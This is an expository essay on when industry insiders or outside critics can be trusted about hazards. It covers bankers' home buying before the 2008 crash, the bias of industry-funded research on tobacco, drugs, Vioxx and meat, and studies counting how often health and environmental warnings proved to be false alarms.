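The last test compared house prices with buyers' incomes. Bankers who knew that their bonuses would soon disappear should have bought cheaper houses relative to their incomes. Instead, the average price they paid rose from 3.2 times their income before the boom to 3.4 times during it, a rise much like the analysts'. This is the weakest of the tests, because the income figures came from mortgage applications and probably leave out some pay.

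The bankers sold somewhat more than the analysts in 2007 and 2008. The difference was mostly among those who had lost their jobs, which suggests they were selling because of financial distress rather than because they foresaw the crash.

### What a house purchase can and cannot show

The bankers' incomes rose by about 37 per cent in the boom, compared with 16 per cent for the analysts, so some of the bankers' extra home buying probably came from larger bonuses. This makes it hard to claim that bankers were more optimistic than everyone else. But their buying still suggests that they didn't foresee a collapse in house prices, since anyone who did could have used a bonus for something else.

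The bankers might have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares. Cheng and colleagues could not see the bankers' other investments, but they did check whether the bankers had passed the risk to lenders. They found that the bankers borrowed about the same share of the price as the other groups and did not favour states where a lender can claim only the house if the borrower defaults.

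The figures are also averages, which can hide a well-informed minority. Suppose a tenth of the bankers had seen the crash coming and bought nothing in 2005, while the rest bought at the analysts' rate of 7 per 100. The group's rate would have been 6.3, too close to 7 to distinguish in a sample of this size. So the study is strong evidence against widespread knowledge of the crash, but it provides almost no evidence about whether forty people in the sample foresaw it.

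A more important limit is that the bankers did not live in the kind of houses they were securitising. *Subprime* loans went to people with poor credit, and a banker could have known that many of those loans were bad while expecting prices in a rich suburb of New York to keep rising. The e-mails about garbage fit this quite well, as does evidence the official inquiry obtained from Clayton Holdings, a firm that banks paid to check samples of the loans they were buying. Between January 2006 and June 2007 Clayton found that 28 per cent of the loans it checked failed to meet the required standards, and the banks accepted more than a third of those anyway.

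Some people in finance had hidden knowledge, but it was about the quality of the loans. They still needed to work out that defaults would rise across the country at once and that the banks themselves would hold much of the loss.

We also can't tell from the purchases why the bankers were wrong. People who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose this work, and others may have talked themselves into optimism once their income depended on it. In the sample, the 161 people who worked for firms issuing the securities did about 6 points worse on their own homes than the 239 who worked for investors. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse than people at the firms whose shares held up best. If the sellers had been lying, they should have done better than their customers, so they seem more likely to have believed what they were selling.

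### Lawyers who knew the property market

If nobody could have foreseen the crash, we can learn little about the bankers from their failure to foresee it. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) set out three explanations of the crisis: bad incentives, bad models and bad luck. To test the bad-luck explanation, they chose property lawyers, who knew about housing but did not trade in it.

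The draft used a smaller sample of 207 bankers and 81 property lawyers, of whom 64 owned a home at some point between 2000 and 2010. From 2004 to 2010 the property lawyers' trading did about 2.6 percentage points better than the bankers' and 2.3 points better than that of other lawyers. Both differences were statistically significant. No property lawyer without a home bought one in 2004 or 2005, while bankers without homes bought at rates of 9 and 17 per cent.

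The property lawyers are weak evidence that people with knowledge of a market and no stake in its boom saw what the insiders missed. Only about 23 of them owned no home in each of those years. They were probably mostly the same people each time, and some may never have wanted to own one. The lawyers who did own homes sold about a dozen between 2004 and 2006. That was a higher rate than the bankers', but the yearly differences could be due to chance after adjusting for age and second homes.

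The property lawyers weren't entirely outsiders either, since they earned their fees from property deals. As far as the records show, they warned nobody, so the public couldn't have learned from them about any trouble they sensed.

The main text of the published article omits the comparison. The article is also more cautious about bad luck, leaving open whether someone who reasoned perfectly from everything the bankers could see would have recognised the bubble. People who did not sell mortgages were relaxed too. At a closed meeting in May 2006, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke described the cooling of the housing market as healthy, and most of his colleagues expected a manageable slowdown.

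### Rajan and Born

Two people who had warned about the financial system were well placed to understand it, but neither worked for a bank. One was Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago finance professor who was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. In August 2005 he told a meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that modern finance might have made the world riskier. He argued that fund managers and bankers were earning large rewards for risks that paid off in most years but went disastrously wrong in a few. Banks were keeping some of those risks, he said, so a shock might make them afraid to lend to one another. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the argument misguided.

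Lending between banks did seize up in 2007 and 2008, though Rajan had not predicted a crash in house prices or given a date. His warning was about incentives, whereas the housing study points to mistaken beliefs. The two are compatible, because a bonus for ignoring a rare disaster rewards bankers who have never thought of it as much as those who know the risk and don't care.

Rajan was an outside critic who relied on published research and figures, and on professional knowledge of how bankers are paid. He had far more expertise than most critics of a technology, so he is closer to Patterson, who measured lead, than to a campaigner.

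Brooksley Born is harder to classify as an insider or an outsider. From 1996 to 1999 she chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US agency that regulates futures, and before that she was a lawyer for clients in the derivatives markets. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. In May 1998 she published a list of questions about whether privately negotiated derivatives needed more oversight. The treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day. Congress blocked her agency from acting, and in 2000 exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

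As a regulator she was an outside critic, though she had stopped working for the industry less than two years earlier. That background probably helped her see how little anyone knew about these contracts. She did not predict a housing crash, and the kind of derivative that did the most damage in 2008 barely existed when she wrote. But the insurer AIG had used such contracts to sell protection against mortgage losses, and it needed a government rescue in September 2008 partly because of them.

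Rajan's and Born's warnings are famous because a crisis followed. Other people warned about other parts of finance in the same years, and those whose predicted disasters never came are mostly forgotten. Two good warnings therefore can't establish that outside critics of finance were generally reliable, but they do show that a person could see important weaknesses in the system without access to any bank's secrets.

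### When a subpoena would have helped

If a regulator could have forced insiders at the cigarette companies to hand over their private opinions in 1958, it would have obtained Teague's survey and Rodgman's chemistry research. At DuPont, it would have obtained test results that existed nowhere else. The remedy for industries like these is to get the documents and protect the witnesses, and much depends on who is willing to come forward.

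The same subpoena, served on mortgage bankers in 2005, would have turned up some rude e-mails about bad loans and a lot of sincere optimism about house prices. That optimism might even have done harm by falsely reassuring regulators. A regulator might have thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a crash and, assuming that insiders knew their business, expected four in five of them to be privately optimistic if no crash was coming, but only one in five if one was. Learning that an insider was optimistic would then have had a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowered the regulator's estimate to about 6 per cent.

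If four in five would have been optimistic either way, which is closer to what the house purchases suggest, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should have stayed at 20. The numbers are invented, but the mistake is real. A listener who has caught insiders lying in one industry may give too much weight to what honest insiders say in another.

One can sometimes guess in advance which case applies. Rodgman could measure the chemicals in smoke, and DuPont's toxicologists could weigh a rat's liver, so they saw evidence of the danger in their daily work. The bankers' daily experience suggested that their loans were safe. American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, and while prices rose, borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance, which hid loans that should have failed. Kahneman and Klein would expect people in these conditions to have confident intuitions but little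 skill.

When insiders don't know about a danger, someone has to investigate it, and ending secrecy removes only part of the obstacle. Cheng and colleagues doubt that changing bankers' pay would be enough to prevent another crisis, and would like securities to be designed so that their owners have a reason to investigate rare disasters. Born's questions might have helped in another way. Each bank knew which derivatives it had sold, but nobody had added them up. A regulator who collected the figures would have learned the total, which no single insider knew.

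## How industry funding changes research findings

Companies pay for much of the published research that people might read when they distrust a company's spokespeople. Most of the scientists who took the cigarette industry's grants continued to believe that smoking kills, so funding need not change anyone's private opinion, but it may still change what journals publish. To find out, researchers have collected studies of the same question and sorted them by who paid for them.

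### 106 reviews of passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California collected 106 review articles, published between 1980 and 1995, on whether second-hand smoke harms non-smokers. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent).

Barnes and Bero found that 29 of 31 reviews (94 per cent) by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded there was no harm, compared with 10 of 75 (13 per cent) by other authors. Reviews by industry-linked authors were therefore about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The British Medical Journal's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* wrongly reported that they were 88 times more likely, because it treated an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The odds were 29 to 2 for industry-linked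 authors and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94, which fell to 88 after adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 477, because only two of the industry-linked reviews reached a different conclusion.

Bero writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that an article's quality was not associated with its conclusions. But the confidence interval for quality ran from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the data could hardly have shown an association if there was one. Some authors may also have doubted the harm before the industry paid them. There was room for doubt, since a large European study later put the extra risk of lung cancer for non-smokers married to smokers at only 16 per cent. Even so, independent scientists do not usually split 94 to 13. Three quarters of the articles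 did not disclose their funding, so most readers could not have allowed for it.

### Trials of drugs and medical devices

The largest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It pools 75 papers. Together, they compared more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). The table shows how many times more often each feature appeared in industry-sponsored studies than in others.

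| Feature of the study | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on benefits | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that match the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane calls the results on harms "similar", but four papers are too few to establish that. The confidence interval runs from sponsored studies being a third less likely than independent ones to make a product look safe to their being almost three times as likely. The evidence is therefore weakest on harms, which matter most to someone deciding whether to trust an assurance that a product is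 safe.

Sponsored studies were better at *blinding* (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment) and no worse on the other standard checks of quality. Sismondo argues that since nothing pushes independent research in one direction, "one can only conclude" that industry funding biases the results. This conclusion is premature, because companies might simply test better drugs.

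Suppose a trial favours a drug 80 per cent of the time if the drug works and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't, regardless of who funds the trial. If 70 per cent of the drugs that companies test work, but only 50 per cent of those that other funders test, then 62 per cent of company trials and 50 per cent of the others will be favourable. The ratio is 1.24, close to the one seen in real trials, even though no trial in this example is biased.

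Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same two drugs but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor, sold by the drug company Wyeth, did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Oostrom found that across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same competitor without its maker. Companies also tested better drugs, and compared them with weaker competitors. The raw difference between sponsored and independent trials therefore comes partly from honest choices about which drugs to compare, but some of it remains when the drugs are the same. The study covers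 only psychiatric drugs and only their benefits, and antidepressants account for most of the effect.

More recent trials also tend to favour their sponsors. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined 600 heavily cited trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Of the 409 with industry money, 364 (89 per cent) reached a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's treatment. That figure proves little, because they give no matching figure for trials without industry money and doctors probably cite a trial more if the treatment worked. Within the 409, conclusions were favourable in 92 per cent of the trials that industry funded alone and 80 per cent of those it funded with others, which is a more telling comparison.

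### Meat and sweeteners

The gap is much wider in research on meat. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) classified 500 studies of meat and health. Of the 63 that the meat industry funded, 47 (75 per cent) reached conclusions favourable to meat and one reached an unfavourable one. Of the 367 with no industry funding, 10 per cent were favourable. The odds ratio for studies with any industry tie was about 16 after adjustment for study design and quality.

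They did not adjust for which health effect each study examined. A short experiment on how well people absorb protein from beef can't find that beef causes cancer decades later. Part of the gap may therefore come from the industry funding research on questions likely to have welcome answers.

Industry funding can also lead to unfavourable findings about a rival's product. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016) examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews funded by sweetener makers reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by the sugar or water industries reached unfavourable ones. Fifteen of the other 23 were favourable. Eight industry-funded reviews are too few to measure the size of the effect, but someone who distrusted only reassuring findings would have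 accepted the unfavourable ones that competitors funded.

Bero co-wrote the passive smoking, Cochrane and sweetener reviews, so they are not three independent confirmations. Other researchers conducted the studies of psychiatric drugs and meat.

### From the question to the press release

A sponsor can first influence research by choosing the question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of projects sponsored by food companies. Forty per cent of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10 per cent looked at highly processed food. The exercise studies may all have been sound, but together they draw attention away from what the companies sell.

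The sponsor next chooses what to compare its product with, in which patients and at what dose. Almost any painkiller will work better than a sugar pill, and a drug will seem to have few side effects compared with a high dose of its rival. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, backed a trial that found the herbal remedy St John's wort ineffective against major depression. Critics objected that the patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters did not expect it to help them.

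Sponsors also choose what to measure and for how long. A published trial of the painkiller celecoxib reported fewer stomach ulcers after six months than with other painkillers. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the trial's authors already had results for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage, but left them out. Philip Morris tried to change the standard of proof by lobbying European officials to disregard any evidence that a hazard less than doubled a risk. Under that rule, officials would have ignored a 16 per cent increase in lung cancer, however many studies confirmed it.

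Some trials are published years late or not at all. In a 1980 trial of a drug for irregular heartbeats, nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo, but the investigators did not publish the result until 1993. Oostrom thinks unpublished trials explain most of the advantage that psychiatric drugs gain from sponsorship. Only 23 per cent of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the sample. Filling in the missing trials, assuming they resembled the unpublished ones that had come to light, removed between 50 and 90 per cent of the advantage. This is a rough estimate, but it fits with the drop in the advantage after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. However, rules on reporting results also changed in those years.

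Finally, industry funding can affect how results are written up. In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies were 17 per cent less likely to have conclusions that matched their results. Sismondo reports that companies spend about 70 to 75 per cent of their trial budgets on contract research firms, and that ghostwriters often draft the articles before the named academic authors see them. In such cases, describing a study as "funded" by a company understates the company's role.

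### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in the United States in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding, and Merck hoped that Vioxx would be gentler on the stomach. In its VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis were given either Vioxx or naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that the patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems. But 20 of them had heart attacks, about 0.5 per cent, compared with 4 patients on naproxen, or 0.1 per cent.

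The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The authors favoured the second explanation. They had some basis for this, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks. Aspirin had prevented 44 per cent in a large trial of American doctors. With only 24 heart attacks in total, chance might have explained some of the remaining difference.

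Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, had first read the results differently. In an e-mail in March 2000 he wrote that the heart problems were "clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked. Merck later said that he changed his mind after looking at the evidence on naproxen.

The journal article on the trial, published that November, reported 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. The other three happened after the authors' cut-off date for heart problems, which was a month earlier than their cut-off for stomach problems. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, had the full figures.

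In 2001 Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol, cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic, used the FDA's figures to compare patients on Vioxx with people who had taken placebos in other trials, rather than with patients on naproxen. The heart attack rate was 0.74 per cent a year on Vioxx and 0.52 per cent on placebo. The comparison was imperfect, because rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of heart attacks, but it was a good reason to run a trial designed to settle the question. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the FDA to ask for further safety tests, but the FDA did not. In April 2002 the drug's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes.

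A second Merck trial, ADVANTAGE, shows how much control a sponsor can have. Its published report left out some patients' deaths. In *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, Leemon McHenry quotes the report's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, as saying that Merck "designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and wrote the first draft. Lisse also said he had accepted the heart data the company showed him.

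David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, could study Vioxx without Merck's data. He and his colleagues used the medical records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health care company, of whom 26,748 had taken the drug. He told the Senate that, compared with a similar drug, high doses multiplied the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death by 3.7 and low doses by 1.5 (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH (Nov. 18, 2004)*). KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley said FDA officials had "silenced" Graham.

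Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, a few weeks after Graham first reported his results. The company's own trial of whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon had found that taking it for more than 18 months doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. Unlike the earlier one, this trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the result. Merck's president said the company had acted within four days of learning the result. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Merck spokesman Heinley (2006) called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false".

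Nobody knows exactly how many people the drug harmed. Graham used the patient records to estimate nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. Using the risks in Merck's trials, he estimated between 88,000 and 139,000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) suggests there may have been 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the risk from a trial of long-term use to all 80 million users, many of whom took the drug only briefly.

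Merck produced the most important evidence against its own drug both times. The outside critics interpreted the first result better, but they could do so only because a regulator had figures that the journal article left out.

### Misleading people with true results

Some of what happened with Vioxx looks like concealment. An industry can also mislead people when every study is honest, as the philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner show in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). In their model, scientists run experiments and share the results with one another. Policymakers run no experiments, but update their beliefs on the results they receive. An industry passes them real results, but only those that suit it. The scientists can settle on the truth while the policymakers grow confident in a falsehood.

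Suppose a study has a 70 per cent chance of finding harm if a product is harmful, and a 30 per cent chance if it is not. The product is in fact harmful, and of 20 independent studies, 14 find harm and 6 do not. A policymaker initially thinks the product is as likely to be harmful as not. Each finding of harm multiplies the odds of harm by 7/3, and each finding of no harm multiplies them by 3/7.

| Studies the policymaker sees | Found harm | Found none | Resulting probability of harm |
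|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 14 | 6 | 99.9% |
| A representative 10 | 7 | 3 | 97% |
| The same 10, plus the other reassuring studies from the industry | 7 | 6 | 70% |
| Only those the industry passes on | 0 | 6 | 0.6% |

A policymaker who receives six reassuring studies from the industry is wrong to treat them as a random sample. Someone who knew that 20 studies existed, and that the industry forwards every reassuring one, could infer that the other 14 had found harm. A register of trials helps because it shows how many studies exist, even if nobody publishes the missing results.

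The industry can also run its own studies and publish only the reassuring ones. Small studies work best for this because chance affects them more. If a product doubles the rate of an illness from 10 to 20 per cent, a study of ten users has a 38 per cent chance of finding no more than the normal rate, while a study of 100 users has about a 0.6 per cent chance. A company that can afford to test 1,000 people could run 100 studies of ten and expect about 38 reassuring results. If it ran ten studies of 100 instead, it would probably get none.

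Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner describe a subtler form of influence in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Scientists in their model use different methods, some of which happen to make the industry's product look good. The industry funds the scientists who already use those methods, without hiding anything or trying to change anyone's mind. With the money, those scientists publish more and attract more students and imitators, so their methods spread.

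This can happen quickly. Suppose half the scientists in a field use a flattering method and half use an accurate one, and funding triples the output of the first group. Each year a tenth of the scientists retire, and their replacements adopt each method in proportion to its share of published papers. After ten years, about 71 per cent of the scientists use the flattering method and write 88 per cent of the papers, though none of them is corrupt.

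Holman and Bruner's historical example is the class of heart-rhythm drugs that included the one in the 1980 trial. Many researchers measured whether these drugs suppressed irregular beats, found that they did, and assumed that this would save lives. In 1989 a large government-funded trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs killed patients. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the death toll at about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s.

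These models show that an industry could mislead people in these ways, but not how often one has. They also assume that policymakers are rather naive, when real ones may discount what a lobbyist gives them. The method that Holman and Bruner describe is harder to discount, because the researchers are independent-minded and sincere.

### What a sponsored result is still worth

Industry-sponsored trials are often well run. Besides being better blinded, trials funded by industry alone were more likely to make their full protocols available in Siena and colleagues' sample (92 against 72 per cent). But only one of the 303 trials in the sample had already made its data available to others, so outsiders could usually read a trial's protocol but not check its results.

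The effect of sponsorship does not appear in every study. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research. Five found a significant association between industry funding and positive results, and six did not. Most of the 11 did not choose their samples systematically, so they don't show that surgery is free of the problem.

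A favourable result may also be true. Suppose a new drug has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. An unbiased trial finds it safe 80 per cent of the time if it is safe and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't, so a reassuring result raises the probability that it is safe to 80 per cent. If a sponsor's choices raise those rates to 90 and 40 per cent, a reassuring result raises the probability to only 69 per cent. A reader who ignores the trial because of who paid for it discards that evidence and stays at 50 per cent.

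With the same numbers, an unfavourable result from the sponsor's trial lowers the probability that the drug is safe to 14 per cent, while one from the unbiased trial lowers it only to 20. The sponsor's result is stronger evidence of danger because its trial was biased towards finding the drug safe. Doctors saw a result of this kind in 2000, when they read that patients on Merck's drug had several times as many heart attacks.

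## How often outside warnings were false alarms

Two studies have counted how often warnings about health and the environment were wrong, and their results seem to conflict. The sociologist Mazur (2004), in *True warnings and false alarms*, judged 13 of 31 health warnings false, or 42 per cent. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as real false alarms, or 5 per cent. Much of the gap comes from differences in what counted as a false alarm.

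### Thirty-one warnings from 1948 to 1971

Mazur took the cases from Edward Lawless, whose team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public. The team picked 45 for detailed study and meant them to be representative, but did not follow strict criteria. It left out routine accidents and most dangers at work, such as mine disasters. Mazur kept 31 warnings, about technologies including DDT, birth control pills, fluoridated water and nuclear tests.

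Lawless published in 1977, and Mazur used such old cases because decades of further research had settled many of the questions. He judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false, but said that experts could still dispute some of these verdicts.

He then looked for signs a reader could have used to judge each warning when it first appeared. The clearest was the warning's source. Warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups, so the officials and citizen groups must have been right less than half the time.

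Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health threats. Mazur found no link between the amount of publicity and the truth of a warning, but 31 cases were too few to reveal anything but a very strong link. If half the warnings had been heavily publicized, the share that proved true could have differed between the two halves by up to about 35 percentage points by chance.

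### Rachel Carson and the signs of a false alarm

Clair Patterson's warning about leaded petrol easily passes Mazur's main test because it rested on measurements Patterson made himself at a leading university. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that warned of harm from DDT and other pesticides, does not. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, Mazur describes Carson as writing as a journalist and a citizen. She had some scientific training but was not a researcher at an institution.

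Carson's warning was one of several. Americans had recently heard a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, adds two mass protests of the 1950s, one by people on the left against fallout from nuclear tests and one by people on the right against fluoride in drinking water. Both movements objected that distant authorities were exposing everyone to small doses of something known to be dangerous in large ones, and worried most about cancer. Carson used much the same arguments and repeatedly compared pesticides with radiation.

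A listener could not have told from the style of argument which of these warnings to believe. The opponents of fluoride turned out to be wrong, but they had better reasons for their warning than many commentators suggested. When American medical and dental associations endorsed fluoridation in 1951, the human evidence on its safety was little more than crude comparisons between towns with different natural levels of fluoride. Mazur doubts that regulators would approve it today on such evidence, though he thinks there was a more satisfying case for its safety by the 1990s.

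Carson fits Mazur's pattern better once her sources are considered. The New Atlantis' *Reading Rachel Carson* notes that her book contained no original research and drew on more than ten years of work by scientists. According to the magazine Distillations, her talent was combining data from many fields into one coherent account. Much of the warning therefore came from ordinary research, but it took a writer to bring it to the public.

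In 1976 the journalist Paul Brodeur warned in the *New Yorker*, which had also serialised Carson's book, that radio waves were harming people at levels far below those known to cause immediate injury. An expert panel in Massachusetts later reviewed the research. *Three Quarters of a Century of Research on RF Exposure Assessment*, co-written by a member of that panel, says it found reports of biological effects at low levels, but not enough evidence to "justify claims of any health hazard". Brodeur shared Carson's profession and some of her readers, but she had much better research to draw on.

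Even Carson, who had strong evidence of harm to birds and fish, had weaker evidence of harm to people. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified DDT as a probable cause of human cancer only in 2015. Counting her whole book as one true warning hides this difference.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner wrote their review for the European Environment Agency, whose first report on early warnings had described only missed dangers. The report's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

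Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to list 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Critics of environmental regulation supplied many of them. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. A regulator must have acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence must have given "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the risk was not there. The table shows how they sorted the cases.

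| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Nitrites can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning. American regulators therefore lowered the permitted amount instead of banning them. Hansen and Tickner are less convincing on nuclear power. They argue that its critics were also worried about waste and the cost of the electricity. Waste is a danger, but high prices don't show that a safety warning was right.

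The most harmful of the four accepted false alarms began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Government scientists recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford agreed. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. In December the government suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated.

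In this case the warning came from officials, and some outside critics disputed it. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's Health Research Group told Congress that everyone was being too alarmist. A campaigner's reassurance can be strong evidence, but the group also hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money, so it may have been acting more on distrust of the government than on a study of the virus.

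Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American law required a warning label. Most scientists now accept that it doesn't have this effect in people. Food irradiation uses radiation to kill germs and insects. In 1968, American regulators withdrew permission to use it on canned bacon after a review found problems such as fewer surviving offspring in animals fed irradiated food. A World Health Organization review in 1981 concluded that irradiated food was safe to eat. The US Department of Agriculture expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to devastate the 1971 harvest as it had the previous one, and had farmers plant extra corn. The disease returned but did much less damage.

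Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved warnings about a technology, and scientists or officials raised the alarm in all four cases. This is partly because the definition excludes any campaign that failed to persuade a regulator.

### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the review, which appeared in 2007, called many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox complained that it treated the deliberately pessimistic assumptions regulators often make as true values, and some ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. For dioxin, it counted an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risk was real.

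Cox's objection is weak for some of the 28 real risks, such as global warming and damage to the ozone layer, for which the evidence is overwhelming. It is strong for the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG), which the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe. Acid rain falls in between. A large American research programme found that it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests but was not known to be harming most others, so a warning about forests in general would have exaggerated a real danger.

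Hansen and Tickner's review lists seven alleged false alarms from Mazur's book, but they accepted none of them as false alarms. They judged two, MSG and mercury in fish, to be real risks. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) confirms that both were among Mazur's cases. Counting those two as true alarms would change Mazur's totals from 18 true and 13 false to 20 true and 11 false. The two studies also disagree about the cranberries, which Hansen and Tickner classed as undecided.

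The undecided cases affect the total more than the disputed real ones do. It is very hard to prove something harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. If experts were 60 per cent sure that each of the 32 undecided risks was imaginary, about 19 would be false alarms, but the review would count none because 60 per cent is below its threshold.

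Counting all 32 undecided cases and all 11 unregulated ones as false alarms would bring the total to 47 out of 88, or 53 per cent. That is certainly too many. The unregulated cases include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The undecided ones include Teflon, and in 2023 the cancer agency concluded that PFOA, a chemical long used to make it, causes cancer in humans. The warning about mobile phones now looks more like a false alarm, because a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that they probably do not cause brain cancer.

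Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that sorting the cases was partly subjective, but say they are confident that real false alarms are few. They argue for more precaution, which may have affected how they classified borderline cases. Many of the people who compiled the original lists argued for less precaution.

Their review may be more useful as a test of reassurances. Each of the 88 cases was listed because somebody had called a danger imaginary or exaggerated, and Hansen and Tickner judged the danger real in 28 of them. Even if Cox is right about half of those 28, claims that a scare was baseless are wrong often enough to be worth checking.

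### The MMR vaccine

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems, most of whom had autism. Parents or doctors recalled that the first signs had appeared soon after the children were vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The paper did not claim to prove a link, but Wakefield told reporters that children should have separate vaccines instead. The paper did not disclose that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers had been paying him.

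Large studies found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, including one of more than 500,000 Danish children in 2002. Ten of the paper's authors withdrew their support for its interpretation in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010. The warning discouraged vaccination, and the share of two-year-olds in England who had had the vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04. In 2012 and 2013, a measles outbreak around Swansea, in Wales, led to one death and about 1,200 reported cases, many of them among children who had missed the vaccine during the scare.

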